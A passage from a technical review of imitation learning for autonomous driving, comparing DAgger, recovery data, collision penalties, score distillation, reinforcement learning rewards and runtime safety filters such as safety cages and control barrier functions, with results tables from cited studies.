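The study did not log the runs or count failures, so these closed-loop results are only observations. The network drove with no other vehicles on the road, so the runs did not test whether it could avoid them. Its inputs included the positions of points along the lane, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. Moving from seven minutes of data to 3.3 hours changed the driver as well as the amount and coverage of the data, so the improvement can't be attributed to coverage alone.

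Planning the coverage of whole recordings also did little to balance the individual training windows. Few windows contained turns, because the car spent most of each 30-second recording approaching or leaving the junction. The car braked in only 2% of windows. A collision-avoidance project would have to plan its coverage by gap, speed and closing speed, and check the balance frame by frame.

### Why strong networks fail ordinary turns

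*LaWanle* (November 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison of DAgger and recovery data in driving. It tests 269 turns in three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild recorded drives as photorealistic scenes. Four published networks planned 86% to 95% of turns correctly when NAVSIM scored their plans on recorded frames. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, they completed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the network and simulator. Replays of the human drives completed 88% to 100%. The networks failed most often by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with another vehicle that were the network's fault.

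To find the cause, the researchers drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starting positions. Most networks had mixed results on 23% to 41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. Successful and failed runs looked much alike on the approach. Ten metres before the junction, four out of five runs were within 2 degrees of the heading in the successful runs, but two out of five of those still failed. The difference appeared inside the junction, where a small heading error was corrected in the successful runs but grew in the failed ones.

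Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers took turns that a network normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction. With the rotation, three networks failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Each network was sensitive to rotation in only one direction, which differed between networks. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

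In the second, they took 71 failed turns and rotated each planned path by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotating the paths by the same angles in random directions rescued three. The correction uses the recorded human path, so a car on the road couldn't apply it, but it shows that many of the failed plans were only slightly wrong.

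The study also measured the increase in error predicted by the theory of compounding error. When the car was placed on the human driver's path inside a junction, one network's plan went outside a 1 m corridor around that path in 2% to 3% of frames. When the network had driven the car there itself, its plan went outside the corridor in 12% of frames.

### Own mistakes and injected mistakes

The researchers then tried to fix the problem through training. They started from openpilot's lane-keeping network, which isn't designed for turns at junctions, and retrained only 5% of its parameters, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. In the first stage, the network learned from recorded human driving. In the second, it drove in AlpaSim, and a program labelled each state it reached with a path back to the line the human driver had taken. Hand-written rules also adjusted its speed.

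| Share of turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lane-keeping network | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| After both stages | 76% | 56% | 47% |

On AlpaSim, the network reached 51% after the first stage alone, so ordinary cloning on better data accounts for more than half of the rise from 19% to 76%. Leaving out the labels on the network's own states lowered the final result by 9 points on AlpaSim, 14 on Odyssey and 15 on HUGSIM. DAgger therefore explains part of the improvement, and its benefit carried over to two simulators the network had never trained in. Removing the speed rules made no measurable difference to the turns.

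The researchers then continued training with a quarter of each batch drawn from the recovery data, in which the car returns to its line after a push. The network learned to undo the pushes and drove 23 of 27 disturbed turns without incident, compared with 14 for a control network trained for equally long on the old data. But on undisturbed turns, the network trained with recovery data did no better than the control in any of the three simulators, and its pass rate in HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. As described earlier, it had come to depend more on the route it was given.

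The likely reason is that an artificial push differs from the network's own errors. The network's heading errors build up over several frames, together with a particular speed, camera view and planned path, and DAgger records them as often as they occur. A push produces a state that the network may seldom reach. DART's noise is artificial but matches the size of the network's errors, so it falls between the two.

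Recovery data may still be useful, because the experiment tested only whether they add anything to a network already trained with DAgger, not whether they could replace DAgger. Most of the fine-tuning runs in *LaWanle* also used a single random start of a single network. ALVINN, which had no DAgger stage, relied on shifted images to stay in its lane. ChauffeurNet, a learned planner from Waymo, combined disturbed paths with losses that penalised collisions, so the effect of the disturbances alone is hard to isolate.

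Labels that steer the car back to a human driver's path work for a turn on an empty road, where the right path hardly depends on other road users. They wouldn't work if the car reached a junction two seconds late and a lorry was now standing on that path. A collision-avoidance rule could still give a sensible label there, because it calculates its action from the current positions. Nobody has repeated the experiment using such a rule to label the states.

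### Replacing the rule as the teacher

When a network is trained on human recordings, there is often no rule that could label its mistakes. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) instead steers the network's own driving towards the recording. At each step, the network proposes several plans, and the simulator carries out the one closest to what the human did. The resulting drives serve as new demonstrations that include the network's small deviations but stay near sensible behaviour. *RoaD* reports needing orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning. In *Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025), an earlier form of this method reduced a planner's collisions by 25.7% and its off-road driving by 33.9%.

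A recording becomes a less useful guide to the right action as the car moves away from the recorded path. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher reads a map and the exact positions of other road users, so it can practise in a fast simulator that draws no images. The camera-based network then drives in AlpaSim. For each state the network reaches, a program places the teacher in the same position, lets it drive on for a few seconds, and uses the resulting path as the label.

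They applied this to two networks, LTFv6 and VaVAM, and compared it with other ways to continue training the networks on the same scenes. The scene score in the table is the average progress along the route, counting a drive as zero if it ends in an at-fault collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded path.

| Further training | LTFv6: scene score | LTFv6: at-fault collisions | VaVAM: scene score | VaVAM: at-fault collisions |
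|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 10.2% | 3.9 | 18.6% |
| Cloning human recordings | 12.8 | 26.0% | 25.2 | 12.8% |
| RoaD's recovery mode | 32.9 | 17.1% | 30.7 | 11.0% |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4% | 37.1 | 13.5% |

For LTFv6, cloning more human driving cut the average open-loop error of the planned path from 4.34 m to 0.60 m but halved the closed-loop scene score. The comparison is a little unfair to RoaD. Its full method needs several plans at a time and both networks produce only one, so Da Col and colleagues could test only the part that pulls the car back to the recording.

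OPTED greatly improved LTFv6's scene score, but it also more than doubled the share of drives that ended in an at-fault collision. The researchers attribute this increase to the retrained network driving further before anything goes wrong, and say its distance between collisions is about the same as before. Even so, the gain in scene score came from staying on the road, with no clear improvement in avoiding other vehicles, which replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the car.

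The study also compared three teachers as labellers in a simpler simulator, where the learner had the same inputs as the teacher. The two teachers with a memory of earlier steps had higher scene scores than the one without. However, their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as their teachers did, compared with 90% for the memoryless teacher's student. DAgger-style training puts the teacher into a state that the student reached, so a teacher with memory has no history of its own to use. Its actions may also depend on earlier events that the student has no record of.

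The car-following formula meets this requirement because its output depends only on the current gap and speeds. A rule with a timer, such as one that waits two seconds at a stop sign, does not meet it, because a single saved state without the timer doesn't show whether the wait has just begun or is already over. The engineers would have to save the timer as part of the state and give it to the network as an input.

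## Training for safe outcomes as well as matching actions

DAgger changes the states a network trains on, but the network still learns only to match a given action or path in each state. The training does not measure whether an error would cause a crash. Other methods include the outcome in the training objective, for instance by penalising collisions or rewarding a safe drive.

### Penalising overlap with other cars

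Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner for Waymo on about 60 days of human driving. Its input is a view from above, 400 by 400 pixels of 20 cm each, which shows the road, the route and other road users. It outputs the car's positions over the next two seconds. For each future moment k, it also outputs a map B_k with the probability that the car will cover each pixel. The collision penalty for that moment is

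(1/WH) × Σ B_k(x, y) × Obj_k(x, y)

where W and H are the image's width and height, and Obj_k is 1 in every pixel that another road user occupied and 0 elsewhere. If the predicted car is certain to overlap a parked car by 1 m by 2 m, the overlap covers 50 of the 160,000 pixels and the penalty is about 0.0003. A second penalty of the same form covers pixels outside the road.

The human drivers in ordinary recordings didn't hit anything, so once the network's positions are close to theirs, the overlap is almost always zero and the collision penalty has almost no effect. Bansal and colleagues therefore disturbed some of the recorded paths. They moved each path's midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point and the original ends. Some of these curves run into other cars or off the road, which keeps the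 penalties active throughout training.

The disturbed paths create a conflict, because the imitation loss teaches the network to follow the same curves that the penalties discourage. Bansal and colleagues gave disturbed examples a tenth of the normal weight. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the training examples, a technique they call imitation dropout. They compared five versions in closed loop, with 20 simulated scenarios for each test:

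| Version | Collided with a parked car | Recovered from a disturbed start |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | about half | none |
| With disturbed paths | about half | half |
| With disturbed paths and penalties | about half | half |
| Same, imitation losses at half weight | about half | all |
| Same, imitation dropout instead | 10% | all |

The penalties made no clear difference in either test until the imitation loss was given less weight. Training on disturbed paths was enough for the car to recover at lower speeds. The remaining 10% of collisions may include some that no driver could have avoided, because in some scenarios the car started too fast to steer around the obstacle. Behind a slow car, imitation dropout did worse than halving the imitation loss's weight, and in two scenarios the car tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road.

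The final version also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Its path error on recorded states was larger than the plain clone's, although it drove far better.

A penalty can also apply before contact. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* adds 1000 × ln(1 + e^z) to the loss for each of three points that shape the planned path, where z is the distance beyond a safe limit and is negative inside it. With z in metres, a point 1 m inside the lane limit adds 313, so the lane penalty is active even in flawless driving. A point 10 m behind the lead car's predicted position adds only 0.05, so the penalty for approaching the lead car is close to zero at normal gaps. The resulting network stayed in its lane where a clone trained without the penalty had drifted out. It still broke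 a safety limit in some car-following tests, all with a lead car that was among the slowest.

### Learning from recorded crashes

The adversarial lead cars that exposed weaknesses in the copy of IPG Driver also caused many collisions. *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) used the states from the last second before each of more than 11,000 of these collisions, 275,000 states in all, together with the copy's pedal positions.

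Their new network outputs two bell curves over pedal positions. It learns the first from the original recordings of IPG Driver and the second from the actions that preceded crashes. In the crash states, an extra loss term pushes the first curve away from the second. The car then uses the centre of the first curve as its action. Kuutti and colleagues repeated their earlier tests on each network, with newly trained adversarial lead cars and ten hours of ordinary driving:

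| Network | Collisions per adversarial lead car | Collisions in ordinary driving | Smallest gap in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original copy | 800 | 0 | 23.8 m |
| One bell curve, no crash data | 63 | 1 | 0 m |
| Two curves without the push | 51 | 2 | 0 m |
| Two curves with the push | 0 | 0 | 11.3 m |

Most of the drop from 800 collisions to 0 came when the network began to output a bell curve instead of a single number, before training used any crash data. But that version still crashed in ordinary driving. The push removed the remaining collisions and corrected the flaw described earlier, so the network brakes when the lead car brakes, even if the headway is above 2 seconds.

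Pushing the copy away from the crash action doesn't specify the right action. If the copy was already braking in the last second, but too weakly, the push could make it brake harder or even more weakly, depending on where the first curve lay. If a program can query the rule, it could label the same states with the rule's actions, as in DAgger, but the study doesn't compare the two methods.

### Correcting unsafe actions during training

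When a safety penalty conflicts with the imitation loss, the learned action depends on the penalty's weight. Suppose the expert's action is −1 m/s², but only braking at 1.8 m/s² or harder is safe. If the squared shortfall from safe braking is weighted ten times as heavily as the squared action error, the combined loss is lowest at −1.73 m/s², which is still unsafe. With this squared penalty, no finite weight brings the action to −1.8 m/s².

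Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, separate the two aims. After each imitation step, the training program takes a block of safety steps:

1. It computes the network's action in each training state.
2. It finds the nearest safe action, called the projection. In the example, −1.3 m/s² becomes −1.8, while −2.2 stays the same.
3. It adjusts the weights to bring the network's actions closer to their projections, then recomputes the projections and repeats.

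The number of safety steps per block grows with the logarithm of the training time. Cao and Borrelli prove that the network's actions on the training states become safe in the limit if each safety step moves them consistently towards the safe set. Under further conditions, the actions also end up within a bounded distance of the best safe imitation. The guarantee covers only the training states, and a car in closed loop soon reaches others.

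They tested the method on a simulated racing car. The expert was a model predictive controller that itself often broke the limits, and DAgger collected the training data. An action counted as safe if the car could then brake and steer towards the centre line without leaving the track in a 15-step prediction. A violation means that the car left the track or faced more than 90 degrees away from its direction. The alternating method's row is for a safety weight of 10:

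| Driver | Runs with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 5.171 s |
| Expert with unsafe actions corrected | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Clone of the expert | 55 of 360 | 5.144 s |
| Clone of the corrected expert | 24 of 360 | 5.189 s |
| Weighted penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 7 of 720 | 5.139 s |

The corrected expert had no violations, but its clone had them in 6.7% of runs, so safe labels alone didn't produce a safe copy. Alternating steps reduced the rate to 1% with no loss of speed. In the penalty method, raising the penalty's weight from its best value of 0.1 to 10 increased violations to 20.7% of runs and slowed the laps.

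The theorem doesn't explain this success, because the racing task didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps needed a correction. Since all states share the same network weights, 88% to 95% of the resulting change in the actions was in states that were already safe.

Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the data. They trained a plain clone from scratch on all the data from a training run with alternating steps. It had violations in 13 of 360 runs, against 110 of 360 for a plain clone trained on data from an ordinary training run. The safety steps had changed how the network drove while DAgger was collecting states, and the resulting data were enough to make a plain clone safer. The track had no other cars, so the result concerns staying on the road.

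### Learning the scores a rule gives to many paths

PDM-Closed rates several candidate paths and follows the highest-rated one. A network that copies only its choice doesn't learn whether the rejected paths were slightly slower or would have caused a crash. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict such ratings, an approach called score distillation.

They grouped 700,000 recorded four-second paths into 8,192 typical ones. For every recorded training scene, a program simulated all 8,192 paths and scored each for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The program used the true positions of other road users, while the network had only cameras and lidar. For each path i and measure m, the network's prediction S has to match the program's score Ŝ, with the loss

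−Σ [Ŝ × log S + (1 − Ŝ) × log(1 − S)]

The network also learns to predict how close each path is to the human driver's. To drive, it picks the path with the best weighted combination of predictions. Closeness to the human's path has the smallest weight.

Score distillation teaches the network about crashes even when the recordings contain none, because many of the 8,192 paths would hit something. It also avoids averaging between passing on the left and on the right, since both paths score well and the path straight ahead scores badly. In the example of the hidden pedestrian, who is present in one frame out of twenty, the network would learn that driving on has a 5% chance of a collision. The network still can't detect the pedestrian, but engineers can choose weights that make it slow down when the risk is 5%.

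On the NAVSIM benchmark, a network trained only to imitate the human's choice among the same paths scored 80.9. Learning the separate scores, with tuned weights, raised this to 86.5. Learning only the combined score gave 80.2, slightly worse than imitation alone. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, where the score rose from 89.1 to 96.0, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 97.2 to 98.3. The benchmark grades planners on the same measures the network learned to predict, so the higher score is weak evidence of safer driving in general.

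*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added scores for obeying traffic lights, keeping to the lane and meeting a stricter comfort standard. More planners of this type have followed, including SparseDriveV2, which *CRAFT* (2026) cites.

All the simulated paths in the original method start from recorded states, and the network never drives during training, so distribution shift remains a problem.

### Rewarding the whole drive

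In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training increases the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. The training states come from the network's own driving, and each action's value depends on what happens after it.

At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of over 100,000 miles of human driving. Their training maximises

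expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the expert's actions

with λ setting the weight of imitation. Where there are recordings, both terms guide the network, and elsewhere it depends mainly on the reward. That reward is zero unless the car comes within 1 m of another vehicle or the edge of the road. A gap of 0.4 m costs 0.6 per step.

The table shows networks trained on the most dangerous tenth of the recordings. A ten-second run counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road. In closed-loop imitation, a second network learns to distinguish the learner's driving from the expert's, and the learner trains to make them indistinguishable.

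| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method was clearly best in the hardest scenes, but over all scenes it failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation. It also covered less distance, because the reward didn't include progress. The recorded traffic didn't react to the car, so falling behind the human driver's recorded position was dangerous. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method. A replayed road user ran into the car in 15 of the combined method's failures and in 6 of those from closed-loop imitation. Adding a small reward for progress restored much of the distance without greatly reducing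 safety.

*CaRL* dropped imitation and used an even simpler reward:

reward = share of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors are 1 in normal driving and lower while the car breaks a softer rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive, so the car gets no further reward, and also adds a penalty of T = 1.

The network received exact positions as input and trained on 300 million steps in CARLA. It scored 64 on Longest6 v2, compared with 73 for the rule-based PDM-Lite and 62 for a network trained to copy PDM-Lite. On the benchmark's measure, PDM-Lite hit other vehicles half as often as the new network did. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the method scored 90.6 and PDM-Closed 92.1. In these 2025 results, reinforcement learning scored slightly below the hand-written rules. Since then, DriveRL has scored higher than PDM-Closed on NAVSIM, and PlanT 2.0,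 a newer network trained to copy PDM-Lite, has scored above 64 on Longest6 v2.

In self-play, copies of the network also drive other cars. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the advantage as an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic becomes more competent as the network improves. The best-known example, Gigaflow (2025), drove over 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The traffic was made up of its own copies, on artificial maps and with identical vehicle dynamics. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce the approach with other software and did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

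*DriveZero* compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-driven vehicles. Self-play showed no consistent advantage across six closed-loop tests, even with twice as many training updates. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines self-play with DAgger instead of reinforcement learning, so that a network driving from images needs less simulated experience.

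### A reward based on the expert's path

Canevaro and colleagues' DriveMLP, which the section on compounding error introduced, uses reinforcement learning but takes its reward from recordings of the expert. At each step, the reward is

0.7 × exp(−d/3k) + 0.3 × exp(−|Δv|/4)

where d is the distance to the expert's position at that moment, k is the distance the expert covered in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in m/s. A car that is exactly k away and 2 m/s too slow earns 0.68 out of a possible 1. The drive ends with a reward of −1 if the car leaves the road, hits something or differs too much from the expert's speed. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so the expert's path remains a sensible target.

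In one experiment, Canevaro and colleagues copied a hand-written rule, the intelligent driver model, on a simulated motorway. They recorded 1,000 of the rule's drives and trained on the roughly 750 that didn't end in a collision or off the road. A plain clone failed in 48.7% of its test drives. The same network failed in 20.0% with a version of Lu and colleagues' combined method and in 7.3% with the path-based reward, compared with about 25% for the rule itself. The copy could improve on the rule because it trained only on successful drives and lost reward whenever it crashed. The network's failure rates are averages over three training runs, and those for the plain clone and the combined method varied by around 20 percentage points between runs.

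On nuPlan's reactive test, the cloned network scored 32.36, the combined method 78.05 and DriveMLP 86.51. Canevaro and colleagues left planners based on traffic rules out of their comparison. *CaRL* reports higher scores on the same test, 90.6 for its own network and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. These two also scored better on at-fault collisions, with 97.1 and 97.9 against DriveMLP's 94.5. The form of the reward may not be the only reason *CaRL*'s network did better, since it trained on five times as many simulated steps.

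DriveMLP's strongest result is its resistance to compounding error. Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the acceleration and steering while the networks drove. Under strong noise, DriveMLP still scored above 82, while Diffusion Planner, a network trained by imitation, dropped from about 83 to nearly 40. Half of Diffusion Planner's training examples included artificial disturbances, so training on fixed disturbances gave much less protection than closed-loop training. Differences in the networks' designs may also explain part of the gap.

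### Whether a reward is just another hand-written rule

A common objection to reinforcement learning is that someone has to write the reward, which raises the same difficulty as writing the driving rule. The designer must still decide how to weigh a delay against a close pass or a hard stop.

Some rewards include a driving rule. Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning driver for CARLA, earned reward for matching the speed and position that a simple hand-written planner would choose. *CaRL* points out that such a reward treats the planner's mistakes as correct, which limits how well the network can learn to drive. It can also create loopholes. Roach earned the full speed reward while stopped at a red light, so the network sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

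*CaRL* rewards what the car should achieve without prescribing how. The total reward is capped at 100% of the route, so the car earns nothing by waiting. Lu and colleagues use imitation for ordinary driving and the reward only for safety. Canevaro and colleagues argue for learning the reward from demonstrations, because fixed traffic rules need exceptions. For example, a car may have to leave its lane or, where the law allows it, pass a red light to make way for an emergency vehicle.

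These replies are convincing for collision avoidance itself, because it is much easier to define a collision than to specify when to brake in every situation. But a network can neglect anything the reward leaves out, as the lost progress in Lu and colleagues' study shows. *CaRL* sets wide limits on acceleration and similar quantities, and warns that the resulting ride might be uncomfortable in a real car. Even DriveMLP depends on hand-written conditions for ending a drive, and its score fell from 86.5 to 79.1 without the collision condition.

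*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies trained to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and coordinate badly with people. Its method therefore also rewards behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. When the expert is a hand-written rule, engineers could use the rule in place of that model, but the network would then inherit more of the rule's mistakes.

### What each method needs

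The methods differ in their requirements as well as their results:

| Method | Closed-loop simulator | Rule that a program can query | Measure of safety | Training states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap penalty | no | no | overlap with road users or road edge | recorded and disturbed |
| Alternating safety steps | only to collect new states | only to label new states | set of safe actions for each state | recorded, or reached by the network |
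| Score distillation | no, only simulated paths in recorded scenes | yes, to score the paths | scores for each path | recorded |
| Reinforcement learning with imitation | yes | no | reward | recorded and reached by the network |
| Reinforcement learning alone | yes | no | reward | reached by the network |
| Reward from the expert's path | yes, replayed traffic is enough | no | conditions for ending a drive | reached by the network |

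Self-play can do without recordings altogether. *TerraTransfer* (2026), for example, takes its road maps from nuPlan but none of the recorded driving.

An engineer who copies a rule in a simulator usually meets the first two requirements already. If the rule is safe and the copy isn't, DAgger is the simpler remedy to try first, because it needs no new measure of safety. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the rule itself causes collisions, but it takes more computing time, about 4.7 times as much as cloning in DriveMLP.

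None of these methods guarantees a safe action in a state the network hasn't trained on. Cao and Borrelli therefore consider it sensible to keep a safety filter as a fallback while the network drives.

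## Keeping a hand-written rule active while the network drives

If a rule needs little enough computation to run in the car, engineers can keep it running beside the network as a safety filter, which is software that can change the network's commands before they reach the pedals.

Suppose the car-following network drives at 20 m/s, 25 m behind a lead car at 16 m/s. The rule's formula gives 0.1 × (25 − 5 − 30) + 0.5 × (16 − 20) = −3 m/s², the hardest braking the rule allows. The network has never trained on such a short gap and outputs an acceleration of +3 m/s².

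### Four ways to combine the commands

With a weighted average, like the blend that had no collisions in the intersection study, the car executes ε × a_network + (1 − ε) × a_rule. At ε = 0.5, the network's +3 and the rule's −3 average to zero, so the car keeps closing at 4 m/s. If the network's output stays at +3, the rule can't compensate because it can't go below −3, and the cars collide after 6.25 seconds.

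If the controller takes the minimum, the car executes min(a_network, a_limit), where a_limit is the highest acceleration a rule permits. If the limit is the rule's own command, the result is −3, and the car can never accelerate harder than the rule would. Engineers may therefore prefer a looser limit that applies only near danger.

With switching, the system executes the network's command until a monitor reports a problem, then the rule's command. The executed command is −3 if the monitor reacts and +3 if it doesn't. Some monitors check the traffic situation. Others check the network, such as the one in SafeDAgger, which predicted when the network would disagree with the rule. Monitors that check the network can miss errors it makes with high confidence.

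With projection, the car executes the safe action closest to the network's output. Cao and Borrelli used the same operation during training. If every acceleration up to −1.5 m/s² is safe, a network output of +3 m/s² becomes −1.5 m/s². For a single pedal command with an upper limit, this is the same as taking the minimum of the command and the limit. When the action also includes steering, projection can combine braking and swerving.

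| Method | Command in the example | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal blend | 0 | the network's error cancels the rule's braking |
| Minimum | −3 m/s² | braking can't prevent the collision |
| Switching | −3 or +3 m/s² | the monitor misses the error |
| Projection | depends on the safe set | the set is wrong, or contains no action the car can carry out |

All four depend on the rule's measurements. If a sensor reports a 25 m gap as 40 m, the rule commands −1.5 m/s² instead of −3 m/s². If the sensor misses the lead car, the rule does not command braking.

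### Safety cages around a copied driver

Kuutti and colleagues used the minimum in 2019 to protect their copies of IPG Driver. Their two "safety cages" calculate the least braking that the situation requires, one from the time headway and the other from the time to collision. The car executes

y = min(y_network, y_cage)

where −1 is full braking and +1 full acceleration. The exact thresholds appear in a later paper, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*. In the table, 1 means full braking:

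| Headway h | Required braking | Time to collision t | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 1.6 s | 0 | over 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 s | 1 − 0.5h | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5t |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 1.5 − h | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 2 − t |
| up to 0.5 s | 1 | up to 1.0 s | 1 |

The stricter of the two cages applies. Both are needed because two cars driving very close together at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, even though the follower couldn't react in time if the leader braked. In the example above, the headway is 1.25 seconds and the time to collision is 6.25 seconds, so the car brakes at 37.5% of full braking instead of accelerating.

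The small copy of IPG Driver crashed six times in ten hours without the cages and never with them. The smallest gap with the cages was 7.3 m. The cages overrode 360 commands of 40 milliseconds each, a total of 14.4 seconds, or 0.04% of the driving time. With about one emergency an hour, that is roughly 1.4 seconds per emergency.

The researchers then added these interventions to the training data, with the cages' braking as the label, and trained the small copy for another 100,000 steps. In a new ten-hour test, the cages intervened 198 times and the gap never fell below 13.1 m. The researchers used the cages as the teacher so that people wouldn't have to label the data, although their own expert was a program that might have labelled every state. They note that there were very few interventions compared with the original recordings, which may explain why the copy still needed so many.

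The cages stayed on in that test, so it doesn't show whether the retrained copy would have crashed without them. The 2021 paper reports tests with the cages off, but its networks were trained by reinforcement learning. A small network trained without cages crashed in all 120 test episodes. A network of the same design, trained with the cages active and a penalty for triggering them, drove all 120 without crashing.

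The cages can only brake, and only for a vehicle in front. They can also act too late. If a network drives at 30 m/s towards a stationary car and doesn't react, the first cage intervenes at a time to collision of 2.5 seconds, when the car is 75 m away. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, stopping takes about 115 m, so even with immediate full braking the vehicle would hit the car at 17.6 m/s. This problem couldn't show up in the ten-hour tests, because the lead car never drove slower than 17 m/s.

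### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a way to calculate which actions are safe before the car reaches the limit. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. For the car-following example, it works like this:

1. Choose a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. Here, let h be the gap minus the distance the car covers in one second, so h = 25 − 20 = 5 m.
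2. Work out how fast h changes. The gap changes at u − v and the car's speed at a, so h changes at (u − v) − a, or −4 − a.
3. Permit only actions for which h falls no faster than α × h per second. This gives −4 − a ≥ −5α, or a ≤ 5α − 4.
4. Execute the permitted action closest to the network's.

The rate at which h is allowed to fall shrinks to zero as h does, so h can't become negative if the car always meets the condition. The constant α sets how early the filter acts. The limit on acceleration is −3 m/s² with α = 0.2, −1.5 with α = 0.5 and +1 with α = 1. If the lead car holds its speed, all three settings keep the gap above one second of travel. With α = 1, the car speeds up for a moment and then has to brake at up to 1.5 m/s².

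When the filter also controls steering, step 4 becomes a small quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. This is an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear limits.

The guarantee fails if the car can't carry out any permitted action. At h = 0, the condition is a ≤ u − v, so a closing speed of 10 m/s requires braking at 10 m/s². A car limited to braking at 3 m/s² can't do that, so a better h would also subtract the braking distance. Wrong measurements are just as serious. If the sensor reads 40 m instead of 25 m, h appears to be 20 m, and with α = 0.5 the filter allows the network's acceleration of 3 m/s².

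### Safe sets in earlier imitation research

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, copied a rule-based driver in CARLA and put a related filter behind the copy. For each nearby vehicle, the filter computes a danger index

φ = D − d² − α × (rate of change of d)

where d is a distance that forms an ellipse around the other vehicle, and D and α are constants. The index rises as the vehicles get closer or approach each other faster. Once it reaches zero, the filter permits only commands that make it fall at a set minimum rate, and projects the car's acceleration and steering onto those commands. A control barrier function starts to restrict the car earlier, while h is still positive.

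With the filter, success over 50 trials rose from 96% to 100% at an intersection and from 84% to 96% at a roundabout. The average distance between collisions rose from 4.0 to 8.9 km in the training town and from 4.5 to 11.7 km in a new town. The filter read exact positions from the simulator, so these gains may not carry over to real sensors. It also covered only other vehicles, and one reported failure was a collision with a fence.

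*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) defines an action as safe if the car could afterwards brake or swerve without a collision, whatever the other drivers do within their physical limits. The program divides the possible accelerations into boxes, checks each box, and moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe box. If no box is safe, the car carries out the last escape manoeuvre that passed the check.

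The networks learned from recorded motorway driving, and in the test each one drove in place of one recorded car. The filtered networks never crashed or left the road, while four unfiltered ones did so in 11% to 22% of runs. With the filter, the networks followed the human driver less closely, and after four seconds they were about 1.7 m from where the driver had been, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 m for ordinary closed-loop imitation. The test left out vehicles behind the car and runs that began in an unsafe state.

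Geiger and Straehle also prove that the network's imitation error grows at most in proportion to the horizon T if it trains with the filter active, but can grow with T² if engineers add the filter only afterwards. For example, a network may have learned to return to its lane by a route that the filter forbids. The filter then diverts the car to the hard shoulder, where the network has no training data, and the car stays there for the rest of the drive. In the motorway experiment, the difference between the two methods was small, and a filter added afterwards also prevented every crash.

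### Filters built on wrong assumptions

A filter's guarantee holds only while its model of the car and road is correct. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this on simulated racing cars. They trained a network by reinforcement learning on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then had it drive on tracks with sharp corners in both directions. To calculate h, the filter simulates braking to a stop with the wheels straight, fully left and fully right, and uses the clearance from the track boundary in the best of the three cases.

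The condition for each step is h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ × h(now), so a low γ makes the filter cautious. In one version, γ depends on how familiar the sensor readings are to a second network. The researchers then reduced the tyres' grip without telling the filter:

| Filter | Crashes in 60 laps, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes in 60 laps, reduced grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
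| Cautious, γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive, γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| γ set by familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

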